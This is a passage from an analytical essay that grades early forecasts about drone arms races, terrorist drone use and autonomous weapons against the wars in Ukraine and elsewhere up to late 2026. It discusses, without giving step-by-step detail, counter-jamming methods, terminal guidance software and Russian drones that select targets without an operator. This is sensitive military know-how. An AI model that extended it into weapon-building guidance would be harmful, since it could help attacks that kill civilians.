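FPV drones are far more numerous. In the first months of the full-scale invasion of 2022, Ukraine relied on TB2s and on small Chinese camera drones that soldiers had bought or received from donors. FPV drones reached the front in numbers early in 2023. Molloy puts Ukrainian output at about 5,000 drones from seven companies in 2022, and at 4.5 million FPV drones from more than 500 companies in 2025. (That is a 900-fold rise, although Molloy gives it as 900 per cent.)

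Figures for how many drones Ukraine used are less reliable. Molloy gives about 10,000 a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. But Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian companies made over 2 million FPV drones in 2024, or around 170,000 a month, and the army is unlikely to have left nearly all of them in storage. The 10,000 figure may date from the start of 2024. If the 2025 figure is right, Ukrainian forces used as many drones in about eight days as the number of long-range drones Russia launched that whole year.

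By July 2026 Ukraine was making roughly 10 million drones of all kinds a year, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy expected 20 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him* (2026). Some of these numbers may describe factory capacity rather than actual output. Kostiuk and colleagues found that the government could pay for only about a third of what the arms industry could make.

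The share of casualties that drones cause is the most quoted figure of the war, and it varies from source to source:

| Who supplies the figure | Period | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Ukrainian drone platoon commander, in Kostiuk and colleagues | 2025 | 70–80% | Casualties at the front |
| Molloy | Up to mid-2026 | About 80% | Battlefield casualties |
| Zelenskyy, in Euromaidan Press | March 2026 | 96% | Russians killed or severely wounded |
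| Fedorov, in Thomas | September 2026 | 95% | Strikes on the battlefield |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Fedorov's figure, as Thomas reported it, is a share of strikes, and a strike may hit nobody. Zelenskyy counted only Russian deaths and severe wounds. The figures also cover different dates, and the share was probably still rising. Kostiuk and colleagues put it below 10 per cent in 2022. Their estimate for 2025 comes from an interview with one officer, Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands a drone platoon and sees only one part of the front.

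Zelenskyy's 96 per cent rests on about 34,000 Russian casualties from drones and 1,363 from artillery and everything else. The total is plausible, since Western intelligence put Russian casualties in 2025 at nearly 415,000, or about 35,000 a month. The split by weapon has no comparable outside check. Drones film what they hit, so a count based on video would favour them over artillery. So would a count that credited a drone for finishing off a soldier already wounded by shellfire. When John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said in July 2026 that American intelligence matched some open reporting from Ukraine, he was talking about how long new Russian recruits survive at the front, not about which weapons cause the casualties.

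Even the lowest estimate is enough to support the grade. Artillery caused about 80 per cent of casualties early in the war, but within four years small drones had replaced it as the main cause. No forecast from 2007 to 2010 described drone use on this scale. Most of these drones still have a human pilot, though a growing number use software to guide them in the final approach to the target.

### Armed groups

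The Islamic State was the first well-documented case of an armed group regularly using armed drones. In October 2016 it killed two Kurdish soldiers with a cheap-looking drone carrying explosives. Two months later, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann noted in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016) that the Pentagon considered the tactic a major threat it was not ready for. During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the Islamic State repeatedly dropped small munitions on Iraqi troops from drones that anyone could buy. Chávez and Swed found in *Off The Shelf* that armed groups were turning to commercial drones as an affordable substitute for military ones in certain tasks.

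This was eight years after Sharkey's speech. In *The Threat of the Use of Small UAVs by Terrorists*, Miasnikov (2011) told a French air force audience that none of the few attempts so far had succeeded. He thought it would be a mistake to overplay the threat. So if "may not be long" meant within five years, Sharkey was wrong.

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, got their drones with help from a foreign government. CNAS lists them, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad among the groups to which Iran has exported one-way attack drones. From late 2023 the Houthis used drones and missiles against merchant ships in the Red Sea, and in July 2024 one of their drones killed a man in Tel Aviv, well over 1,500 km from Yemen. Sharkey had asked how long it would be before terrorists joined in. He reasoned that the weapons could be copied and built from hobby parts. He did not mention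 that a state might supply them, although by then Hezbollah had been flying Iranian-supplied drones for more than three years.

Smaller groups also began using drones. Hamas used them against Israeli border posts in its attack of 7 October 2023. In the Sahel, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has attacked soldiers with modified commercial drones. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, both the army and the M23 rebels use drones, according to Drone Wars UK, and an army drone killed the rebels' spokesman, Willy Ngoma, in February 2026. Rwanda backs M23, so it is again hard to separate what a group can do alone from what a friendly government does for it.

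Sharkey's word "replace" makes a much stronger claim than "use" would. A proper test would count drone attacks and suicide bombings by the same groups in the same years, and rule out other causes for any fall in suicide bombing, such as the Islamic State's loss of territory. Good data on armed groups' use of drones came late. In *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology*, Swed and Chavez say they built a dataset from open sources because earlier work had so little evidence that it led to speculation and bad policy.

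The histories of particular groups give little support to the claim that drones would replace suicide bombing. Hezbollah had given up suicide bombing by the end of the 1990s, before it flew its first drone over Israel. The Houthis never depended on suicide bombers, so their drones made up for the lack of an air force instead. In Mosul, the Islamic State sent large numbers of suicide car bombs at the same troops that its drones were attacking. Suicide bombings have also continued since armed drones became common, for example at a church in Damascus in June 2025. Horowitz and colleagues had made a more modest version of Sharkey's claim, that groups short of people might use drones instead of suicide bombs in some situations. That may well have happened, but it falls far short of drones replacing suicide bombs as a standard weapon.

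### The people who doubted it

The Register's *AI prof* ridiculed Sharkey's speech the same day. It warned readers of the "ATTACK OF THE ROBOT TERRORISTS" and suggested that reporters and "media profs" were feeding each other headlines. It mocked the claim by exaggerating it into a slaughter that might wipe out humanity, though the university had encouraged this with its own headline about a threat to humanity. Because the article was a joke, there is little in it to grade. A reader who concluded from it that terrorists would not use cheap drones would have been right for about eight years and then wrong.

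The security scholars Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli raised more serious doubts in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They argued that building an advanced weapon takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using it takes trained people, bases and communications. They tested this on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled. They concluded that concern about the spread of drone warfare was "significantly exaggerated".

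They drew firmer predictions from this in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016). They wrote that drone warfare was "unlikely to spread quickly" and that only the richest and most advanced countries would field drones that could shift the balance of military power. They argued that drone wars between states were not viable then or in the near future, and that terrorists would get more for their money from mortars and car bombs. They cited France, which had spent about 15 years on failed programmes before it bought the Reaper in 2013, and Turkey, which had not managed to build its own Predator and was trying to buy Reapers too. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, they wrote that drone strikes "would still not proliferate" because the supporting systems were too complex and costly.

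The Turkish example was the first to prove wrong. By 2021 Turkey was the world's largest supplier of military drones. Four years after the article, Azerbaijan and Armenia used drones in an interstate war. Drone Wars UK has since listed many cross-border episodes: Algeria accused Morocco of a lethal strike on trucks in 2021, a human rights group reported a Djiboutian strike inside Ethiopia in January 2026, and Niger accused Chad of a strike that October, which Chad denied.

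Their mechanism held up better than their predictions. Iraq's trouble with its Chinese drones is what they would have expected, and they had already pointed out that the first Iraqi drone strike hit Iraqi soldiers. Ukraine also had to build the organisation they described. It set up a separate branch of the armed forces for uncrewed systems, and Molloy records new military specialties for operating and maintaining particular kinds of drone. Kostiuk and colleagues found that the army could not shorten the training. But Ukraine, a much poorer country than France, did all this in about three years, under the pressure of war.

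The argument perhaps failed most clearly on communications. Gilli and Gilli had noted that most countries own no communications satellites and so could not fly drones much beyond 100 km, but Ukraine rented the service from a private company, Starlink. They were also right that existing drones were easy to shoot down or jam, but this held back the spread of drones less than they expected, because an army that loses thousands a day can carry on if each one is cheap enough. The loitering munition, one of the three types on which they had tested the theory, was among the fastest to spread in the next few years.

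Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann were more careful in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016). They counted almost a dozen states with armed drones and judged claims that drones would "soon remake warfare or international politics" to be unwarranted. They predicted that air defences would keep drones from playing a decisive role in wars between states. They also predicted that governments would keep using drones against terrorists and domestic opponents, and that autocrats would find them useful for repression because fewer soldiers would have to agree to shoot.

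Several parts of this forecast have come true. Burkina Faso, Mali and Ethiopia have used imported drones against rebels at home, and armed groups took up small drones much as Horowitz and colleagues expected. Horowitz and colleagues limited their claims to "current-generation" drones and named swarms, stealth and speed as developments that might change the situation. The change came mainly from low prices and large numbers, which most closely match what they wrote about swarms.

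Their "soon" should get the same two readings as Sharkey's. By the end of 2021, five years on, the main evidence against their claim was the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. By December 2026, drones have plainly remade the war in Ukraine. It is less clear that they are "winning weapons", because so far they seem to have done more to prevent a victory than to produce one. Ratcliffe credited them with holding Russia to a gain of about 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 18 months.

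Sarah Kreps, one of the three, also told Fortune in *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016) that buyers of Chinese drones formed a lower tier, without the satellites and foreign bases that gave the United States its global reach. She added that the drones' shorter range did not make them less deadly. Her description has held up well. Gilli and Gilli had identified the same two tiers but mostly dismissed the lower one.

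### Who foresaw the cheap parts

In the early 2000s most specialists expected the danger to come from large aircraft. Gormley and Speier (2003) stressed that drones were growing larger and that some could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. AVweb quoted Rear Admiral Chris Parry, a British officer, as expecting "a Cessna programmed to fly into a building". Gormley also considered model aircraft, but he thought their small payloads limited them and worried more about kit aeroplanes. He was probably right that converting a kit aeroplane was too hard for most groups, but he was wrong about which aircraft they would choose.

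Miasnikov came closest on this point. In his 2011 talk, he argued that the most likely threat came from small model aircraft, because amateurs could legally buy parts and complete kits once available only to professional teams. Sharkey and Singer gave similar reasons in 2008 and 2009, in less detail. But all three were describing terrorists and hobbyists. None wrote that a national army would build its main weapon from the same parts, or that it would need millions of them.

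They also said little about where the parts would come from. Both Russia and Ukraine depend on China for chips, magnets, motors and batteries, and Kostiuk and colleagues report that Chinese export restrictions have exposed how vulnerable this makes them. Sharkey claimed that the race would be "difficult to stop", and nobody has stopped it. The missile agreement's 500 kg threshold is too high to cover FPV drones. But this dependence means that a single exporting country could slow the race considerably, at least until others learned to make the parts. Ukraine has already begun to replace Chinese components with its own.

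### Grades

| Part | Arms race (Sharkey, Singer, Altmann) | Terrorist weapon (Sharkey) | Gilli and Gilli | Horowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Borne out | Partly borne out: groups adopted drones but kept suicide bombing | Not borne out | Partly borne out: right about rebels and armed groups, wrong about wars between states |
| Mechanism | Borne out: falling prices and ready-made parts | Partly borne out: hobby parts, but also supplies from Iran | Partly borne out: organisation mattered but did not keep poorer states out | Partly borne out: air defences stopped large drones better than cheap ones |
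| Timing | Partly borne out: late on the short reading, right on the long one | Not borne out by 2013, partly by 2026 | Not borne out | Partly borne out: mostly right to 2021, wrong by 2026 |
| Scale | Not gradable: no figure | Not borne out: "replace" was too strong | Not borne out | Partly borne out: "decisive" was too strict a test |
| Actor | Partly borne out: many states, but they overlooked Turkey | Partly borne out: armed groups, mostly with remotely piloted drones | Not borne out: middling and poor states led the spread | Borne out |

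The outcome supports Sharkey's unqualified winter 2008 statement about the arms race better than his more tentative claim about terrorists. Gilli and Gilli were about as confident as Sharkey, but their forecast held up less well. Gormley's 2005 assessment was correct within its limits, since he restricted it to "at present". His unqualified 2008 statement can't be graded on the evidence here, because it was about kit aeroplanes and the groups chose something else.

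Miasnikov's forecast that the threat would grow was correct, though he gave no date or scale. In July 2008, four years after the report, a regional branch of the Russian interior ministry cited his institute's work in an order telling its officers to watch model aircraft clubs for people planning attacks. He learned of the order from a copy that hobbyists later posted online, and said he did not know whether it had prevented anything or had done more harm than good.

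## The forecast that humans would give up the decision to fire

Nearly all the armed drones that spread after 2016 had a human pilot or flew to coordinates a human had chosen. In 2007 Sparrow thought it "increasingly likely" that armies would eventually give up this control and trust robots to identify and destroy targets. His better-known argument, about who could be blamed for what the robots did, matters in practice only if this forecast was right.

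### Why Sparrow expected it

Sparrow saw an "obvious tension" between armies' good military reasons for building autonomous weapons and their official promise not to let the weapons use their autonomy. He argued that the pressures that led armies to buy robots would also lead them to let the robots choose targets and decide when to fire.

One pressure was the speed of combat. Missiles were getting faster and better guided, so pilots in particular had less time to react. Sparrow wrote that in the "not-too-distant future" humans would often have too little time to make a life-or-death decision, and that only robots could fight effectively in such combat.

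The radio link was another reason to expect humans to give up the decision to fire. A remotely operated weapon is useless if enemy jamming, terrain or weather interrupts its link. Sparrow thought the communications network would be an early target, because a successful attack on it could disable a whole robot force. A weapon that needed no supervision would survive longer and could operate further away.

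Sparrow also argued that weapons that had to wait for human approval would be at a "substantial disadvantage" against weapons that did not. As soon as one country could field weapons that did not wait, every other country would have "a powerful incentive" to do the same. He claimed only that the incentive would exist, which is easier to confirm than the claim people often attribute to him, that other countries must follow.

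He gave few dates. He wrote that requiring an operator to approve each decision to fire would avoid the problem "in the short-to-medium term", which implies that such a rule could last for some years, but he did not forecast how long armies would keep to it. He was more definite about hardware. He described his examples, including the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), as weapons already in production or likely to be deployed "in the next decade", which means by 2017.

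Sharkey forecast that the change would arrive "piecemeal" and with little notice. He was vague about when, saying only that it would come in the "near- to mid-term future".

### Weapons that already chose their targets

Some weapons met the definition of an autonomous weapon long before either man wrote. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from about 1990, flies to an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the transmitter. Nobody approves the target after launch. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried since 1980, can detect an incoming missile by radar, assess whether it is a threat and open fire without a command from the crew. Sparrow listed two more American examples, the SLAM-ER cruise missile, which could select a target once it reached its area of operations, and a munition called BAT, which homed in on the sound of tanks.

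Armies were willing to give up the decision when the target produced a distinctive signal. A military radar that is transmitting, or an object heading for a warship at twice the speed of sound, is rarely harmless. A military lorry is much harder to pick out on a road that civilians also use. LOCAAS was supposed to recognise vehicles by their shape, but it never entered service. A fair test of the forecast is therefore whether armies have let software choose targets from the ordinary objects in a camera image.

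The older weapons are also evidence against the simplest form of the competition argument. Israel sold the Harpy to several countries, including China, and for about twenty years few others hurried to match it. The Harpy did one narrow job, and armies without it were at little disadvantage.

Phalanx is good evidence that speed can lead humans to give up the decision to fire, but it had been in service for 27 years when the article appeared, so Sparrow earns little credit for it. He expected the change above all in air combat, where it has hardly begun. He cited military commentators who thought that the "generation-after-next" of fighters would probably have no pilot. The next generation at the time was the F-35, and the F-47, which the United States ordered in March 2025 for the generation after that, is designed to carry a pilot. Software flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights in 2023,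 with safety pilots on board. In Ukraine speed has mattered less than he expected, since the pilot of an FPV drone usually has several minutes between take-off and impact.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from the civil war in Libya. In March 2021 a panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo for the UN Security Council reported that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, had hunted down convoys and soldiers loyal to General Khalifa Haftar as they retreated the previous spring. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition with four rotors, small enough for one soldier to carry. The panel said these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

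Many newspapers reported this as the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone, but the panel described no particular attack by a Kargu-2 and attributed no death to one. It also gave no evidence, such as data from a recovered computer, that anyone had used the autonomous mode in combat. The Kargu-2 can also fly under an operator's control, and the panel's statement that the weapons had "remotely engaged" the convoys fits that use at least as well as autonomous use.

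The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator gives the command. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the company had advertised the drone's autonomous features before the controversy. The evidence supports only the conclusion that a weapon sold with such features was present in a war by 2020. The claim that it chose and killed people on its own remains unproven, so it does not count in the forecast's favor.

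### Jamming in Ukraine

Sparrow's point about the radio link was hard to test at first, because American drones mostly flew over enemies who could not jam them. Russia later jammed drones along the whole front in Ukraine.

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served in a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in late 2024 and early 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that he joined with high hopes and left "a bit disillusioned", partly because jamming so easily threw the drones off course. In an essay for the website War on the Rocks, Jajcay wrote that 43 per cent of the team's sorties hit the intended target, or between 20 and 30 per cent if he included the missions the team had to turn down. He blamed bad weather and faulty drones as well as jamming.

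Sparrow did not consider that the company providing the link could also cause it to fail. In November 2026 new speed restrictions applied to Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite service, over Ukrainian-held territory and along the front. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that after three days every mission that relied on Starshield had failed, including flights by interceptors that hunt Russian attack drones.

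Ukraine's main technical countermeasure to jamming has been terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight. Axe dates its large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025. In 2026 it spread to "middle-strike" drones, small fixed-wing aircraft that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. He puts middle-strike output at tens of thousands a year but does not estimate how many drones of either kind have the software.

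Besides jamming, it solves the problem of blocked signals. A drone diving towards a target often loses its signal behind a hill or a building, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons. The study also finds that a civilian computer the size of a credit card, costing about $100, is powerful enough for the job. An ordinary FPV drone costs roughly $400 to $500, so the computer adds a fifth to a quarter to the price, before any charge for software.

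The effect on hit rates is less certain than the cost. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80. She made this estimate before most of these drones had reached the front, so it is not a count of their results there. Jajcay's team hit its targets with 43 per cent of its sorties without such guidance, more than twice the top of her starting range. A team like his would have gained much less than the increase she estimated. Axe believes that the software has "largely solved" the jamming problem, but he gives no hit rate.

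### How much choice the operator keeps

With terminal guidance, a human still decides what to attack. Once the link is gone, the operator cannot call off the attack, even if a civilian walks up to the vehicle in the last few seconds. The same is true of an artillery shell in flight, and few people would call a shell autonomous.

Operators can also end up deciding less, because some systems now find possible targets before they do. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), a soldier was delighted that the software could spot a target from a kilometre away and frame it with a little square when he might not see it at all. An operator who cannot make out the object has little basis for rejecting the software's identification.

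The Molfar Intelligence Institute cites research by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, of the peace research institute SIPRI, on the same problem in software that recommends targets. People tend to trust a computer's suggestions more than their own judgement, and they have less time to check each one as the number grows. At the extreme, the operator only presses a button to confirm. Sparrow described an early form of this in 2007, in which a fighter pilot relies on a computer to label other aircraft as friend or foe. The rules can therefore still require human approval when the human is no longer deciding much. No published figures show how often Ukrainian or Russian operators reject the software's suggestions, so it is impossible to say how far this has already happened.

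### Drones on a cable

Fibre-optic drones are another way to counter jamming, and they leave the pilot fully in control. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and steering commands that would otherwise go by radio. Jammers can't block the signals, and radio detectors can't pick them up. Russian units used these drones in numbers from 2024, notably against Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, and Ukraine soon copied them.

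Sparrow assumed that armies could overcome an unreliable link only by removing the operator. But they could also make the link more reliable, as they did with the cable. Engineers found other ways to do this, such as changing frequencies and relaying the signal through a second drone, which kept millions of drones with no autonomy flying.

The cable can snag or break, and its weight leaves less room for explosives. Each drone still needs a trained pilot, and Ukraine is short of people. Early cables reached about ten kilometres and later ones twenty or more, which is enough for the front line but far too short to hit a supply convoy 150 miles (240 kilometres) behind it. The incentive to use software therefore grows with distance from the front.

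The share of all drones that fly on a cable is uncertain because production totals usually count cable and radio drones together. Knowing that share would show how often the problem was solved without software.

### Attacks without an operator

Russia has gone further than terminal guidance with at least two types of drone. One is the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described publicly in 2025. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but no equipment that would let an operator control the drone. The drones flew in groups and appeared to follow one another by painted markings. From this, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, but it calls the result "not comprehensive autonomy but functional independence at the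 tactical edge". The drone can finish one attack alone, but people still plan the operation.

The clearest case so far involves the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. On 3 July, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that AI-controlled versions were flying over Zaporizhzhia and that ordinary drone detectors might give no early warning of them. Three days later, one exploded near a petrol station in the city, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

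Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from *The New York Times*'s investigation of the attack. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of them sending radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas. Investigators found a civilian Nvidia computer inside, worth a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, and experts found code in it that showed which kinds of object the drone was supposed to attack, along with pictures of the terrain.

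Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials and investigators, who are not neutral. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the computers from two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. But a drone without an antenna or a cable can't be flown by a remote pilot, and outsiders can check the captured machines for these parts. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

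The software's decision was fairly narrow. Russian operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, and the software was meant to find a propane tank once it arrived, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tank. So a human chose the place and the type of object, and software chose the specific object. The SLAM-ER could do something similar when Sparrow wrote about it, but it was an expensive missile used by a rich country, whereas Russia can send Molniyas at a city in waves.

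Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. The earlier CSIS study had mentioned "civilian casualties" from the V2U. Both statements can be true if those casualties were all wounded rather than killed, but the study's summary does not include that detail.

Similar reports came from Kyiv in early December 2026. Russia increasingly uses drones with automatic target detection there to get round jamming, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Skuratov (2026) in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to the Ukrainian president, said that when such a drone is jammed, it normally keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, but another setting makes it strike wherever it is. On 3 December one jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre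 and killed at least four people, and another killed one person in a block of flats.

If Beskrestnov is right, these drones have more freedom than the Molniya, because they search until they run out of fuel and could cover much of a city. But nobody has published wreckage evidence like that from Zaporizhzhia, and neither of the two fatal hits is a documented case of software choosing the target.

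The word "autonomous" is ambiguous here too. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* of 5 December reports that the drones used in the attack on Kyiv on 2 December had an "autonomous guidance system", and adds that some Russian designs can also find and select targets. Autonomous guidance can mean only that a drone navigates without satellites. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did that in the 1980s by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, as the Molfar Intelligence Institute notes. One analyst cited by Kryzhanivska counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over Kyiv in 48 hours and thinks that Russia is using the city to calibrate their software. It is unknown how many of those drones chose their own targets.

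### Whether one side made the other follow

Ukraine is testing such weapons as well. According to Meduza, Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were trying out systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that choose their own targets. By late August nobody had reported any deaths from them. Ukraine says the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May.

Two enemies worked on the same weapon in the same summer, roughly as Sparrow's competition argument predicts. But this is weak evidence that one caused the other to act, because both faced jamming and might have built these weapons anyway. The Molfar Intelligence Institute contrasts Russia, which it thinks is moving deliberately towards full autonomy, with a "civilised world" that keeps a human in the loop, but the tests in Crimea make that contrast less sharp.

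The same study also supports Sparrow by arguing that the last step, removing the human who confirms the target, no longer depends on any technical advance, because even software that was wrong a quarter of the time would be good enough for an attacker with plenty of cheap drones. It adds a reason for removing the human that Sparrow did not have. An operator can steer a drone onto a moving target far behind the front only with a satellite network such as Starlink or a chain of relays. An army without either can hit fixed coordinates at that distance, but it needs software to hit anything that moves, even if the enemy never attacks its communications.

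### The ladder in late 2026

| Who decides | Where it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A human steers until impact, by radio or cable | In very wide use on both sides |
| A human chooses the target and software steers the last stretch | In large-scale use: Ukrainian FPV drones since 2025 and middle-strike drones since 2026, as well as Russian drones |
| A human chooses the place and type of target, and software chooses the object | Russian combat use of the V2U and the Molniya, and Ukrainian tests in Crimea |
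| Software searches a wide area and chooses among ordinary objects | Reported over Kyiv but not yet documented |

Meduza reports that until the summer of 2026, both armies used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target. The drones that cause most of the war's casualties are therefore still mainly aimed by humans. Ground robots are further behind. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* reports that a Ukrainian robot drove nearly 20 km by itself on a combat mission in November, but that is a much smaller step than firing without an operator.

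People close to the subject expect faster change. In October, Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Zelenskyy has warned that artificial intelligence could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible "within the next few years". Both statements imply that neither change had happened by the autumn of 2026. They are also new warnings, and Zelenskyy's will be easy to grade because it includes a date.

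### Grades

| Part | Sparrow (2007) | Sharkey (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Borne out: software has taken over more and more of the attack | Borne out |
| Mechanism | Partly borne out: right about the radio link, mostly wrong so far about speed, unproven on competition | Borne out: "piecemeal" describes the route through terminal guidance well |
| Timing | Not borne out for the weapons he expected by 2017; "eventually" is not gradable | Not borne out by 2013, partly borne out by 2026 |
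| Scale | Not gradable: no figure | Not gradable: no figure |
| Actor | Partly borne out: national armies, but with cheap drones instead of advanced aircraft | Partly borne out, for the same reason |

Sparrow's best forecast was that the radio link would become the main weakness of remotely operated weapons. Hardly anything in the wars of the time suggested this, and the trends of 2008 pointed to more Predators with operators in Nevada. His forecast of how armies would respond was less accurate. He compared weapons that need a human with weapons that do not, and left out the partial solutions that armies adopted first. Those solutions have kept humans choosing most targets for nineteen years after his article, which is long for a "short-to-medium term".

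His wording mostly matched the outcome. "Increasingly likely" and "eventually" fit a change that began late and is still small. His claim that all nations would have a powerful incentive "as soon as" one of them could field such weapons was too strong, given that the Harpy was in service for a long time and drew little attention.

Sharkey's "little notice", which the grades leave out, was half right. The general trend was easy to see, since soldiers, companies and ministers all talked about it, and Ukraine had found Molniyas without antennas before the fatal attack. But the people at the petrol station had no way of knowing what kind of drone was coming, and the public learned of it seven weeks later.

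The Future Combat Systems manager promised Sparrow that a human would approve decisions to fire. That promise can't be graded, because the programme ended before it put any armed robot into service.

In 2026 Russia also met, on a small scale, Altmann's condition for his forecast of more civilian casualties, so there are now a few real cases to check for the harm he expected.

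## The forecast that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians

The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried software for finding a propane tank. Nobody has reported that the software could also tell soldiers from civilians, as the law of war requires attackers to do. Sharkey forecast that machines would not be able to make that distinction for decades, and perhaps never would. Arkin forecast that they would eventually make it better than human soldiers.

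### Sharkey's three claims

In texts and interviews from 2007 to 2012, Sharkey made separate claims about recognising objects, telling friend from foe, and weighing civilian deaths against military gain. One of these claims could be right even if the others are wrong.

The best-known example about objects comes from Scientific American, which in 2008 summarised the problem for an article on Sharkey by writing that computers could not manage "simple visual discriminations such as picking a cow out of a barnyard scene". Sharkey's own example was a child. In February 2008 The Register (2008) quoted him as saying that he could "imagine a little girl being zapped" for offering a robot her ice cream. In his winter newsletter article, he wrote that this "could" happen because a robot could not "even discriminate between weapons and non-weapons". These statements describe the machines of the time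 and an accident they might cause, and Sharkey gave no date by which either would change.

On 3 August 2009, the BBC's *Call for debate on killer robots* (Palmer, 2009) reported Sharkey's view that technology able to tell friend from foe reliably was "at least 50 years away". The journalists paraphrased him. Nathan kept "reliably" in *The art of war*, but Hartley left it out of *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots*. Without that word, a machine that did slightly better than guessing would prove Sharkey wrong.

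Sharkey (2009) was more precise in print early that year, in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*. He wrote that for 25 years robot weapons would "at best" be like the BLU-108, an American bomb. It releases four warheads that detect hot objects and check their shape with a laser. He wrote that over a town the warheads would destroy buses, cars and lorries, because they can sense a target but cannot tell an innocent one from a military one.

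Sharkey had become more pessimistic by the time he wrote *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He allowed that machines might gain "some limited sensory and visual discrimination" in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but suspected that human-level discrimination "may be computationally intractable". His deadlines therefore range from 2034 to 2059 to possibly never, though he added in a footnote to the 2012 paper that a surprise could change his mind.

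He thought robots lacked sensors good enough to tell civilians from fighters, a definition of a civilian that a programmer could write down, and common sense about what was happening on a battlefield. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which is little help to a programmer. He conceded in 2009 that if everyone fighting wore clearly marked uniforms, robots might pose much the same problems as ordinary bombing, but he expected armies to use robots mainly against insurgents.

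The last claim concerns proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In winter 2008, Sharkey wrote that "there is no quantitative measure" a robot could use for this. In August 2009, Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* quoted him as saying that "there's no software that can make a robot proportional". Nathan's summary, that no computer could make such a decision, sounds more permanent than Sharkey's own words.

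### Arkin's forecast

In November 2008 Arkin told The New York Times that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can", according to Georgia Tech's *Can Robots Be More Ethical Than Soldiers?* (2008). His articles were more careful. *Ethical Robots in Warfare* (2009) said that robots would "ultimately" behave more humanely than people under fire, and stressed that "ultimately" was the key word. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, from around 2013, still described the goal as attainable, "but not soon and not easily".

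Arkin's main reason was that a robot does not need to protect itself. A frightened soldier who is unsure about an approaching car may shoot first, whereas a robot can wait, even at the risk of being destroyed. Robots would also feel no anger or desire for revenge, and might have better sensors and combine information faster. He also hoped that soldiers would behave better if a robot in their unit could report them.

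He also pointed to the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew were under stress, and people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. The case fits his argument well because the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while some of the crew reported that it was diving at them.

Arkin wanted the robots only to do better than people, which was a low bar. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cited the Army Surgeon General's 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought all civilians should be treated as insurgents.

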